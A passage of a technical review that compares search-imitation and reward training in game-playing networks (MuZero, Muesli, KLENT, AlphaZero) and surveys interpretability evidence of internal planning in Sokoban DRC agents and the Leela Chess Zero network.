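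A two-step search can be useful in Sokoban, even though a push can ruin a puzzle long before the player gets stuck, because the search can use value estimates that already reflect distant consequences. Suppose a position is six moves from a solution. Once the value function gives high values to positions four moves away, a two-step search can find them. Training on its results then helps with positions further back. MuZero's value targets speed this up, because in Sokoban they include the rewards from the next ten moves actually played. Information about the distant future therefore reaches the policy through returns and value estimates, much as it can in reward training.

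Hessel and colleagues went further and used only one step. Their agent, Muesli, combines a policy gradient with a target of the form

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\exp\big(\text{clip}(q(a)-v,\,-1,\,1)\big)}{z},$$

where $q(a)$ is the model's one-step estimate of the return after action $a$, $v$ is the value of the current position, and $z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The clip limits the difference to between −1 and 1. In the three-move example from the start of the report, with correct value estimates and no rescaling, the target changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to about 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27. It raises the good move and lowers the others without examining any replies.

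With a large network, Muesli matched MuZero on Atari, with a median score of 1,041% of human performance to MuZero's 1,047%. In 9×9 Go it won about 75% of games against Pachi, though this isn't comparable with Hamrick and colleagues' 40% because the training set-ups differed. It still fell short of a MuZero-style agent that used search. Adding search to Muesli only at evaluation closed part of the gap. The rest presumably came from training with search, so a network can probably still learn something from deep search in Go.

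Deep targets therefore don't seem necessary for strong play on most of these tasks, but they might still matter for internal planning. A network trained on shallow targets could rely on heuristics, or it might have to work out the long-term consequences of moves itself, because judging a Sokoban position requires knowing whether every box can still reach a goal square. The evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent trained on reward makes the second possibility credible.

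Varying search depth would be a useful test of this, because the target can remain a set of visit shares while the search that produces it changes. But Hamrick and colleagues measured only reward, so their results can't show whether networks trained on shallow and deep searches chose their moves in the same way.

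## Five board games with one network and one budget

Every version of MuZero that Hamrick and colleagues tested learned from at least a one-step search. Ota and colleagues compared search-based training with methods that never search during training, using the same network design and budget for all of them. This is the closest match to the missing comparison for playing strength, and a search-free method produced the strongest play.

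### Six algorithms on one network

The games were Animal Shogi (a relative of Japanese chess on a 3×4 board), Gardner Chess (chess on a 5×5 board), 9×9 Go, 11×11 Hex and Othello. Three of the algorithms use search, namely AlphaZero and its variants TRPO AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero. Of the three that don't, DQN learns a value for each move and plays the highest-valued one, PPO is the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, and KLENT is the team's own method. KLENT starts from random weights, so unlike the REINFORCE network of 2017, it contains nothing learned from a search.

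All six algorithms trained a network of six residual blocks, the type AlphaZero uses, and only the outputs differed. The AlphaZero agents and PPO output a policy and one value for the current position. KLENT output a policy and a value for each move, and DQN output only the move values.

The budget was a number of simulator evaluations, each a single step of the program that applies the game's rules. A search with 32 simulations uses about 32 evaluations to choose one move, while KLENT uses one. The main results are win rates against a fixed, pretrained opponent for each game. In these tests, all networks chose their moves without search.

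### A full target without a search

KLENT looks for a new policy $\pi'$ that favours moves with high values, stays close to the current policy $\pi$, and keeps some randomness. In each position it maximises

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \;+\; \alpha H(\pi').$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the network's estimate of the return after move $a$. The KL divergence, $\sum_a \pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The entropy, $H(\pi') = -\sum_a \pi'(a)\log\pi'(a)$, is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Writing both out and collecting terms gives

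$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\big[\,Q(a) + \beta\log\pi(a) - (\alpha+\beta)\log\pi'(a)\,\big].$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so at the maximum no shift of probability between two moves can bring any gain. The derivative with respect to $\pi'(a)$ must therefore be the same for every move:

$$Q(a) + \beta\log\pi(a) - (\alpha+\beta)\big(\log\pi'(a)+1\big) = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\pi'(a)$ gives the target:

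$$\pi'(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\beta\log\pi(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

In the three-move example, the policy gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and their correct values were 0.5, 0 and 0. With the settings that Ota and colleagues used in all five games, $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the target probabilities are about 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03. The network then trains to match these by minimising cross-entropy, as it would with visit shares.

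This also helps with neglected moves, which the policy gradient handled poorly. Suppose A's probability had fallen to 0.01, with B at 0.60 and C at 0.39. The average policy-gradient push on A's raw score would be only about +0.005. KLENT's target for A would be 0.54, a push of +0.53. KLENT also samples its training moves from $\pi'$, so it would play A in about half of the games that reached this position, which would test the high estimate. But if the network's estimate of A is too low, the target will keep A's probability low.

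After each game, KLENT adjusts its value estimate for every move it played towards a λ-return, a weighted mix of forecasts made one move later, two moves later and so on up to the final result. Setting λ to 0 uses only the forecast one move later, which may be biased, and setting it to 1 uses only the final result, which is noisy. KLENT uses about 0.88. In a preliminary test on 9×9 Go, the team estimated true values by averaging 1,000 playouts from the same position and found that an intermediate λ gave the smallest total error.

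### What the visit shares approximate

KLENT's formula resembles one that had already turned up inside AlphaZero. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed that the visit shares of an AlphaZero search approximately maximise

$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) - w_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y), \qquad w_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

where $y$ is the new policy, $q(a)$ the search's value for each move, $N$ the number of simulations, $|A|$ the number of moves and $c$ the constant in the search rule. The exact solution is $y(a) = w_N\,\pi(a)/(z-q(a))$, with $z$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. For the three-move example with 100 simulations and $c=2$, it gives A, B and C about 72%, 17.5% and 10.5%. The example supposed 70, 20 and 10 visits, which is close.

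The search gets near this solution because each simulation goes to the move where an extra visit would most increase the objective, a result Grill and colleagues proved by treating visit counts as continuous. The weight $w_N$ shrinks as simulations accumulate, so a longer search relies more on its own values and less on the network's initial probabilities. If the solution stays fixed during the search, no visit share can differ from it by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. With 18 actions, that limit is 0.25 after 50 simulations but 0.74 after five, so visit shares from a very short search can be a poor approximation.

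The team tested this on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with a scaled-down MuZero. Training on the exact solution instead of the visit shares produced most of the improvement they found at five simulations per move, but made no noticeable difference at 50.

Search-distilled training therefore has separate parts. Something estimates the value of each move, a formula turns the values into a target, and the network learns to reproduce the target. Search is needed only for the estimates, and KLENT gets those from a network trained on returns. The reverse substitution is possible too, since Soemers and colleagues put search values into a policy-gradient update. All four combinations exist:

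| | Values from search | Values from returns |
|---|---|---|
| Network learns a full target | AlphaZero | KLENT |
| Policy gradient | Soemers and colleagues | REINFORCE |

A study that compares AlphaZero with REINFORCE changes row and column at once, so it couldn't attribute a difference in planning to search.

Gumbel AlphaZero is also further from copying visit shares than its name suggests. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the algorithm adds random noise to the policy network's raw scores, takes the highest-scoring moves as candidates and gives more simulations to the better ones. It examines so few moves that their visit counts would make a bad target. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) reports that the algorithm builds the target from the search's values for the moves it visited and uses the value network to fill in the rest. Gumbel AlphaZero and KLENT therefore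 both turn values into a full target, and they differ largely in where those values come from.

### The results

Gumbel AlphaZero was the strongest baseline. It needed 300 million simulator evaluations to reach an average win rate of 50% across the five games, while KLENT needed 75 million.

Most of that advantage came from 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello, where KLENT was far ahead of the search-based methods. In Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, KLENT and the search-based methods learned about equally fast. Ota and colleagues point to the number of legal moves, which averages 7.5 in Animal Shogi and 9.5 in Gardner Chess but 42.3 in Go and 90.6 in Hex. A search needs more simulations when there are more moves to check. Othello doesn't fit this explanation, since it averages only 8 legal moves.

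The team also held matches in which every agent, including the fixed opponent, ran 800 simulations per move. Each agent had trained for 800 million simulator evaluations.

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Gardner Chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Average | 32.2% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

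KLENT also had the highest average when search was used at evaluation, even though it had trained without search. Its lead in Othello and Gumbel AlphaZero's lead in Animal Shogi are within the margin of error. As with full MuZero, these scores measure the network and search together.

In 19×19 Go, with a larger, 20-block network, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. When the two final networks played each other with 800 simulations per move, KLENT won every game.

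The AlphaZero baseline seems soundly implemented, since it beat a well-known open-source version in 87 of 100 Othello games. But its results depended heavily on the number of simulations per move during training. After 800 million evaluations in 9×9 Go, AlphaZero won 8% of games with two simulations, 69% with eight and 15% with 64. When the number of evaluations is fixed, a longer search gives better targets but leaves fewer positions to train on. KLENT won 89% with the same number of evaluations, so it still outperforms a tuned AlphaZero in Go, but by much less than a comparison with a badly tuned one would suggest.

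Counting simulator evaluations also leaves out the computation used to update the network, and KLENT makes more updates per evaluation because every move it plays becomes a training example. In 9×9 Go, KLENT overtook the fixed opponent in over 25% less time than the AlphaZero agents. That saving is useful but smaller than the fourfold saving in simulator evaluations.

With more training, AlphaZero caught up, also reaching 89% in 9×9 Go at 16 simulations per move. This took 4 billion evaluations, five times KLENT's budget. Ota and colleagues say that learning efficiently doesn't imply a higher final level, and that search may still be better for anyone with thousands of GPUs. Their experiment, like the one in 2017, mainly measures how fast each method learns.

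### Muesli, five years earlier

Muesli had already narrowed the gap in 2021, when it matched MuZero on Atari with only a one-step look-ahead in its updates. Hessel and colleagues combined both kinds of update from the table of combinations above, so Muesli's policy loss contains an ordinary policy gradient and a term that pulls the network towards a full target. Earlier work had found that which kind works better depends on the task, and Hessel and colleagues saw the same on individual Atari games. The combination typically did at least as well as the better one alone.

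The Muesli experiments also varied how much of the target the network received, which helps test whether the fuller target is what makes search imitation effective. When Muesli estimated the pull towards the target from one sampled action per position, its median Atari score was about 300% of human performance. The score rose with more samples, and with 16 it was comparable to the score with the whole target. The extra information helped, but the agent could learn well from much less, perhaps because the policy gradient supplied some of what was missing.

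Muesli's results also show how much a ranking of methods can depend on the network. On Atari with a fairly small network, Muesli beat an agent that used MCTS for both acting and learning. Limiting the depth of that agent's search improved its score, which suggests that the small network's model was too inaccurate for deep search.

Unlike Muesli and MuZero, KLENT has no learned model, so if a probe found future moves in its network, training on multi-step predictions couldn't be the reason.

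### Why the winner changed

Search imitation beat reward training in Hex in 2017 but lost to it in 2026. The 2026 comparison used a larger board and a different search, but the biggest difference is probably the reward algorithm. The 2017 comparison used REINFORCE, which had no value network, learned only from the move it had played, and had nothing to stop a lucky run of games from changing the policy too much. The 2026 comparison used KLENT, which estimates a value for every move, has a training target that covers all moves, and uses two penalties to keep learning stable.

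The results for PPO and DQN make this explanation more convincing, because both were less efficient on average than Gumbel AlphaZero in the 2026 experiment. If Ota and colleagues had left out KLENT and used PPO to represent reward training, the comparison would again have favored search imitation. Better networks and faster hardware can't explain that, since all the methods shared them.

PPO uses a value estimate to reduce noise and limits how far the policy can change, but it updates the policy using only the return of the move played. DQN estimates a value for every move and has no separate policy. KLENT combines features of both, and Ota and colleagues removed some of its parts to see which mattered.

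Without the entropy term, performance fell significantly in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy became almost deterministic. The formula shows how this can happen. If one move's value is 0.01 higher than another's, each update without the entropy term multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 1.1, so after 50 updates they exceed 140 to 1. With the entropy term, the odds settle at about 1.4 to 1. These figures assume that the values stay fixed and the network matches each target exactly. A value difference that small could easily be an error, which would go undetected if the policy never tried the other move.

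Without the KL penalty, the policy changed abruptly and played much worse in 9×9 Go. Replacing the λ-returns with forecasts from one move later, or with final results, also weakened play, especially in Go and Hex.

The spread among reward methods was enormous. These are win rates in 9×9 Go after 800 million simulator evaluations:

| Method | Search in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KLENT | No | 89% |
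| AlphaZero, 8 simulations per move | Yes | 69% |
| KLENT with the KL divergence reversed | No | 61% |
| AlphaZero, 64 simulations per move | Yes | 15% |
| KLENT with entropy counted as reward | No | 14% |
| Munchausen DQN | No | 2% |
| V-MPO | No | At most 1% |
| Discrete SAC | No | At most 1% |

Grill and colleagues' account of AlphaZero uses the reversed KL divergence. KLENT did 28 points worse with it, a larger difference than the 20 points between KLENT and the best AlphaZero. V-MPO also discourages large changes to the policy, but barely learned to play. GRPO, a reward method prominent in language-model training, was still at 1% after 400 million evaluations.

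Some of the low scores may reflect poor tuning. Ota and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for KLENT in 9×9 Go, and they don't claim that V-MPO and Discrete SAC are ineffective everywhere. KLENT and AlphaZero also differ in more than search, since AlphaZero had no value output for individual moves. A search-based agent can have such an output, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares AlphaZero agents with and without it in chess and 9×9 Go.

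Work on full-size Go gives another reason not to judge reward training by one algorithm. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero, a relative of DQN, from scratch without search, and it reached roughly the level of AlphaGo. QZero begins with a warm-up stage that uses final game results as targets, because an untrained network's forecasts are too unreliable to learn from. It also uses entropy to keep its play varied and gradually reduces that effect. Training took five months on seven GPUs, and Liu and Wang had no search-trained network with the same budget for comparison. But the result makes it hard to blame Q-learning itself for DQN's weak results.

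The choice of algorithm matters even more in a study of planning. Suppose a researcher trained one network with AlphaZero and another with PPO, and found look-ahead only in the AlphaZero network. The PPO network might lack look-ahead because reward doesn't produce it, or because the network never became good enough at the game to need it. Similarly, a badly tuned search could make it seem that imitating search doesn't produce look-ahead. Using a strong algorithm for both networks would make either result easier to interpret.

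KLENT would be a good candidate for the reward side, partly because it plays well and partly because its network has to forecast the result of every legal move from the current board in a single pass. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, applies each candidate move and then uses the network to evaluate the resulting position. KLENT's task might push its network to represent what happens after each move, though the network could instead learn which shapes on the board usually go with a good result. Ota and colleagues did not test any of their networks for planning.

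## Sokoban: planning in a network trained on reward alone

Researchers have found plans inside networks trained by policy gradient, on reward alone, to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They have also changed those plans to steer the agent and worked out part of the mechanism that builds them.

### Why greedy moves fail

A Sokoban level is a grid, here 8×8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent must push every box onto a target. It moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved.

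The agent that Bush and colleagues trained received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and the last box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns +1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never collect the +10. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, but a +10 30 steps away is still worth about 4. Reward training will therefore discourage the greedy push, provided the network can distinguish this level from one where the same push is harmless, which requires information about the far end of the corridor.

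Memorising solutions helps little, because Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 different training levels. They also made medium and hard sets from levels that previously trained networks had failed ten times in a row.

### A network laid out like the board

The DRC that Guez and colleagues designed has a memory shaped like the board, with each layer storing 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square with a convolution, which combines numbers from the 3×3 patch around it using the same weights everywhere on the board. The version that most later studies used has three layers and runs them three times before each action, for nine rounds of computation. The memory then carries over to the next action. A separate connection spreads averages and maximum values across the whole board.

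The design contains no search algorithm and no rules of Sokoban, but it had a large effect on results. These are the shares of unseen levels that different networks solved, all trained on reward:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three ticks | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
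| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |
| Value iteration network (built to resemble a planning algorithm) | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet had about 25 times as many weights as the DRC, so size doesn't explain the DRC's lead. The DRC agent solved about 5% more of the medium levels when the researchers held it still for a few steps at the start of a level. A smaller version of the recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra steps.

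### Reading plans from the memory

Bush and colleagues trained a three-layer, three-tick DRC on 250 million transitions (single steps of the game), after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They then looked for two pieces of information about each square: whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and whether the agent would push a box off it, along with the direction of each move. Each has five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never), and the researchers got the correct ones by letting the agent play on and recording what it did.

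The smallest probes were linear classifiers whose only input was the 32 activations one layer stored for the square being classified. Larger probes used the activations for a 3×3 patch of squares. Baseline probes used the contents of the same squares on the board instead of the network's activations.

"Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with how many of the true cases it finds. The macro score averages the five results equally. Averaging the published scores for each answer gives:

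| | Agent moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the network's memory | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 patch of the network's memory | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| 3×3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers. Including the neighbouring squares doubled the baseline's scores but raised the network probes' scores much less, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

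The baseline is fairly weak because it is linear and sees only a small part of the board. A more powerful classifier that sees the whole level might predict the agent's route much better. These scores show that the information is easy to read from the network, but not that the network uses it.

The plan is more like a set of directions marked on the board than a list of actions such as left, left, up, right. Probes trained to predict the action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer of the memory did only slightly better than their baseline.

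### Plans that grow

Holding the agent still for five steps gives the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan got steadily better at predicting the agent's later behavior. Pictures of the plans show routes extending forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once.

Some pictures of the network's plans also suggest that it evaluates them. In one level, it first planned to push a box along a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from the squares it needed to reach. Within a few ticks, it switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a detour. It was less reliable when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, which it used in three of the five published examples. These are hand-picked cases in specially built levels, so they show that the network can revise its plans but not how often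 it does so.

A more systematic test used levels like the corridor example above, with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares and 80 levels of each length. The agent solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridors without extra time, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. We would expect this if the network has to extend a route back along the corridor before it can detect the conflict at the entrance. It's harder to explain with a heuristic that recognises bad pushes from the look of the board.

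### Steering the agent

To test whether the plans cause behaviour, Bush and colleagues used the probes in reverse. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$. Adding it to the memory $g$ at square $(x,y)$,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

makes the probe read that answer more strongly. If the network uses the same information, the agent should act on the new plan.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They wrote "never" onto the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

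| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, probably because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. Their results also varied widely between sets. The intervention works partly by closing the short route, and adding only the arrows succeeded less often, especially for the agent's own path.

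Another experiment is less open to this objection. It used 200 levels in which a greedy push would block a corridor, and the agent could not solve any of them without extra time. Adding arrows to the agent's memory at the corridor's entrance let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Random disruption might divert an agent from a good route, but it is much less likely to supply the missing step of a solution.

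The box plans were easiest to read in layer 2, but interventions on them worked best in layer 3. High probe scores are therefore an imperfect guide to which part of a network controls its behaviour.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million transitions for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. Most of the plan representation appeared in this first fifth of training, as did the ability to solve more levels with extra time. Copies with clearer plans also gained more from the extra time. Both measures might have risen only because the agent was getting better at Sokoban, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

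*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found a similar pattern in a separately trained DRC. Most of the benefit from extra time appeared within 70 million training steps. The benefit grew slightly until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The team suspected the network had learned when to take more time on its own.

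### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in loops

The FAR.AI team tested its network on the hard levels, where greedy play fails. A probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To change the plan, the team raised the probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$ with the smallest possible change to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

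where $p$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction. If the output is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes. This redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases. The network often resisted pushes that would obviously trap a box, so the team also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5%. The corresponding figures for the agent's own direction were only 7% and 21%, although the probe could read that direction fairly well. The box routes seem to be the main plan, with the agent's walking fitted around them.

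The team also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. The network's memory changes during a loop even though the board doesn't, which gives the plan more ticks to develop. Each step in this version carried a penalty of 0.1, so a four-step loop loses 0.4. Ignoring discounting, the loop increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of the +10 for finishing by more than four percentage points.

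Several results support this explanation. On medium levels, most of the 13,702 recorded loops began within the first five steps, when a mistake is most likely to ruin the level. On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51% versus 68%), and it improved faster during the loop. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the team trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents often stood still instead of looping.

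The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search explicitly, which would mean generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. It found no representation of a plan's value and no clear sign of two plans held at the same time. The thinking time a level needed also didn't track the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

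### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network from FAR.AI, revised part of that account. The network's three layers have 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them store routes. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers could read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

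Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 7. The plan is to push the box right at each square from 1 to 6. The network first activates the "right" channel at squares 1 and 6. Its convolution weights then copy the activation along the row, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. If each round adds one square from each end, the active squares go from 1 and 6 to 1, 2, 5 and 6, and then to all six. Working from both ends takes about half as many rounds as working from one. The paper calls these weights plan extension kernels. Other kernels let the plan turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker, so the plan stays straight where possible.

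Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels can carry the negative numbers back along the route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. Where two routes would move a box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both remained active.

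To test the labels, the researchers erased what channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 route channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels directly also steered the agent better than the earlier probes had, raising the success rate for the agent's own movements from 21% to 53%. The probes had evidently relied partly on channels that predicted the agent's behaviour without causing it.

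When the researchers also strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 ones (8×8 plus a border of walls). They found the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between routes in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

This is strong evidence of internal planning as Bush and colleagues define it. The network forms routes, removes those that run into obstacles and acts on what remains. But it evaluates routes more crudely than MCTS does. It usually chooses a shorter route because the route's two ends meet first, and the channels don't seem to store a prediction of its reward. The method is also specific to moving things around a grid.

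### What reward can take credit for

Reward was enough to produce planning in this network. Its training included no solutions or moves found by search, and unlike MuZero, it wasn't trained to predict rewards, values and policies several moves ahead. But we can't tell from this how much the choice of reward mattered, because the network's design suits the algorithm it learned. A 3×3 convolution can easily copy activation to the next square, and the ticks allow the network to do this repeatedly. A DRC might learn the same algorithm from any training signal that favours good moves.

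In their appendices, Bush and colleagues vary the network's design. A DRC with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of unseen levels after 100 million transitions, and one with nine layers and a single tick solved 94.2%. Probes could decode future moves and pushes from both networks, and interventions could steer both. A ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory showed similar signs of planning. Its plans for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block and its plans for the agent up to about the sixteenth, so successive layers may play the same role as ticks in a DRC. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

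So neither repeated ticks nor a memory appears to be necessary. But all these networks used convolutions on a grid and learned from reward. To measure the effect of reward, we would need to vary the kind of training and keep the architecture fixed, but these experiments did the opposite. It would also be useful to probe for plans in the two recurrent networks without a grid-shaped memory. The larger one learned to solve 74% of levels, and the smaller one got no benefit from extra time. If neither had plans, that would suggest that reward produces planning only in networks with a suitable design.

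Pacing is the behaviour most likely to depend on reward. A good planner gains nothing by returning to an earlier position, so a network trained to copy its solutions would see few if any loops to imitate. A network trained on reward can learn to loop because the extra time to compute helps it succeed. This is a prediction, since none of these studies probed a DRC trained on search targets.

### Sokoban agents that learned from a planner

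Search-trained Sokoban agents exist, but they differ from the DRC in too many ways to settle the question. MuZero solved 97% of levels in Hamrick and colleagues' study, but it had a different architecture and used search at evaluation. The reward-trained networks in the table above scored from 56% to 99% after the same billion steps, so a gap between MuZero and a DRC could easily come from the architecture alone.

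Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate Fast-Forward, a general-purpose planning program, by predicting its next action. The planner solved 45,000 puzzles, made from 9,000 wall layouts with five sets of starting and goal positions each. On 9×9 grids, the best version of the network, which had 14 convolutional layers, solved 97% of new puzzles with one box and 87% with two. It also avoided some dead ends that lay many steps ahead.

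These figures can't be compared with the DRC's, because the DRC handled four boxes and trained on hundreds of millions of steps. Unlike the DRC, the imitation network also received a picture of the goal position, trained on extra examples made by treating later positions in a solution as goals, and learned to predict how many steps remained. In a test with less data, learning to predict the remaining steps raised its success rate from 81.4% to 84.4%. If a probe found look-ahead in this network, it might come from that prediction task rather than from imitating the planner. The same difficulty arises with MuZero.

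Groshev and colleagues' network failed most often because it got stuck in loops. It had no memory and always took its most probable action, so once it returned to an earlier position it would repeat the same moves forever. A DRC can leave a loop because its memory has changed in the meantime. Looping can therefore be a fault in one architecture and useful in another, which is another reason not to compare training methods across different networks.

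The original DRC paper comes closest to a matched pair. Guez and colleagues trained the same networks on reward and, separately, by imitating an expert's moves on the training levels. They wanted to know whether larger networks generalise better, so they compared only how accurately a large and a small DRC predicted the expert's moves on new levels. They didn't specify whether the expert used search or look for plans inside the networks that imitated it.

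## Chess: look-ahead in networks trained on search results

The Sokoban networks learned to plan from reward. In chess, researchers have looked inside networks that learned from search results, mainly the Leela Chess Zero networks. They have found clear signs of look-ahead, but the evidence for planning is weaker than in Sokoban and comes from a small, carefully chosen set of positions.

### The network and its training

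The studies described here switch off Leela's search and take moves directly from the policy output. The network then makes one forward pass through its 15 layers for each position, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass. It still plays well without search. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied T82, a Leela Chess Zero transformer with 109 million parameters. They describe it as trained by supervised learning on searches guided by an earlier network. Its name, however, suggests that it came from one of the project's official runs, in which each new network plays the games that train the next one. Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* explains that labels like T60 belong to these runs,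 while community members train other networks on the stored games. The project calls the official method reinforcement learning, but the policy is still trained to match the share of search visits each move received, so T82 learned from search results under either account.

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network from DeepMind?* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning considerably improved one network's results on the hardest puzzles, compared with another network of the same architecture. The label "reinforcement learning" could mislead here too. Both kinds of training run use search results, so this is not the missing comparison between search imitation and reward.

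Jenner and colleagues also fine-tuned T82 before studying it. The original network takes the last eight positions as input, which makes it hard to construct altered boards for experiments. They trained it to give the same output with or without the earlier positions, and it lost no strength. Some of the attention heads they had already examined seemed to work as before.

This network, too, learned directly from reward, because its policy and value outputs share the same 15 layers and the value output learned from game results. Look-ahead may have formed in those layers because it helped predict the winner, rather than because it helped match visit shares.

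### Choosing the puzzles

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network represents that move when it chooses the first.

The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, filtered to keep those that seemed hard to solve by heuristics. A puzzle was kept only if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10%, while Leela assigned each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to assign the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

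### Patching, attention and probes

The main test was activation patching. The researchers ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's output but barely affected the weak network's. They then copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the second run into the first. If the winning move became less likely, that square held information Leela needed.

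They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square also mattered at some layers, as expected. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

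Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This is a striking effect for one of about 1.5 million weights, but it also means most puzzles didn't depend heavily on this path.

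Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the "rook heads" could carry information about what the rook would attack from there. The puzzles tested all had solutions longer than three moves, and blocking that information lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. This is the paper's best evidence that the network computes the consequences of a future move.

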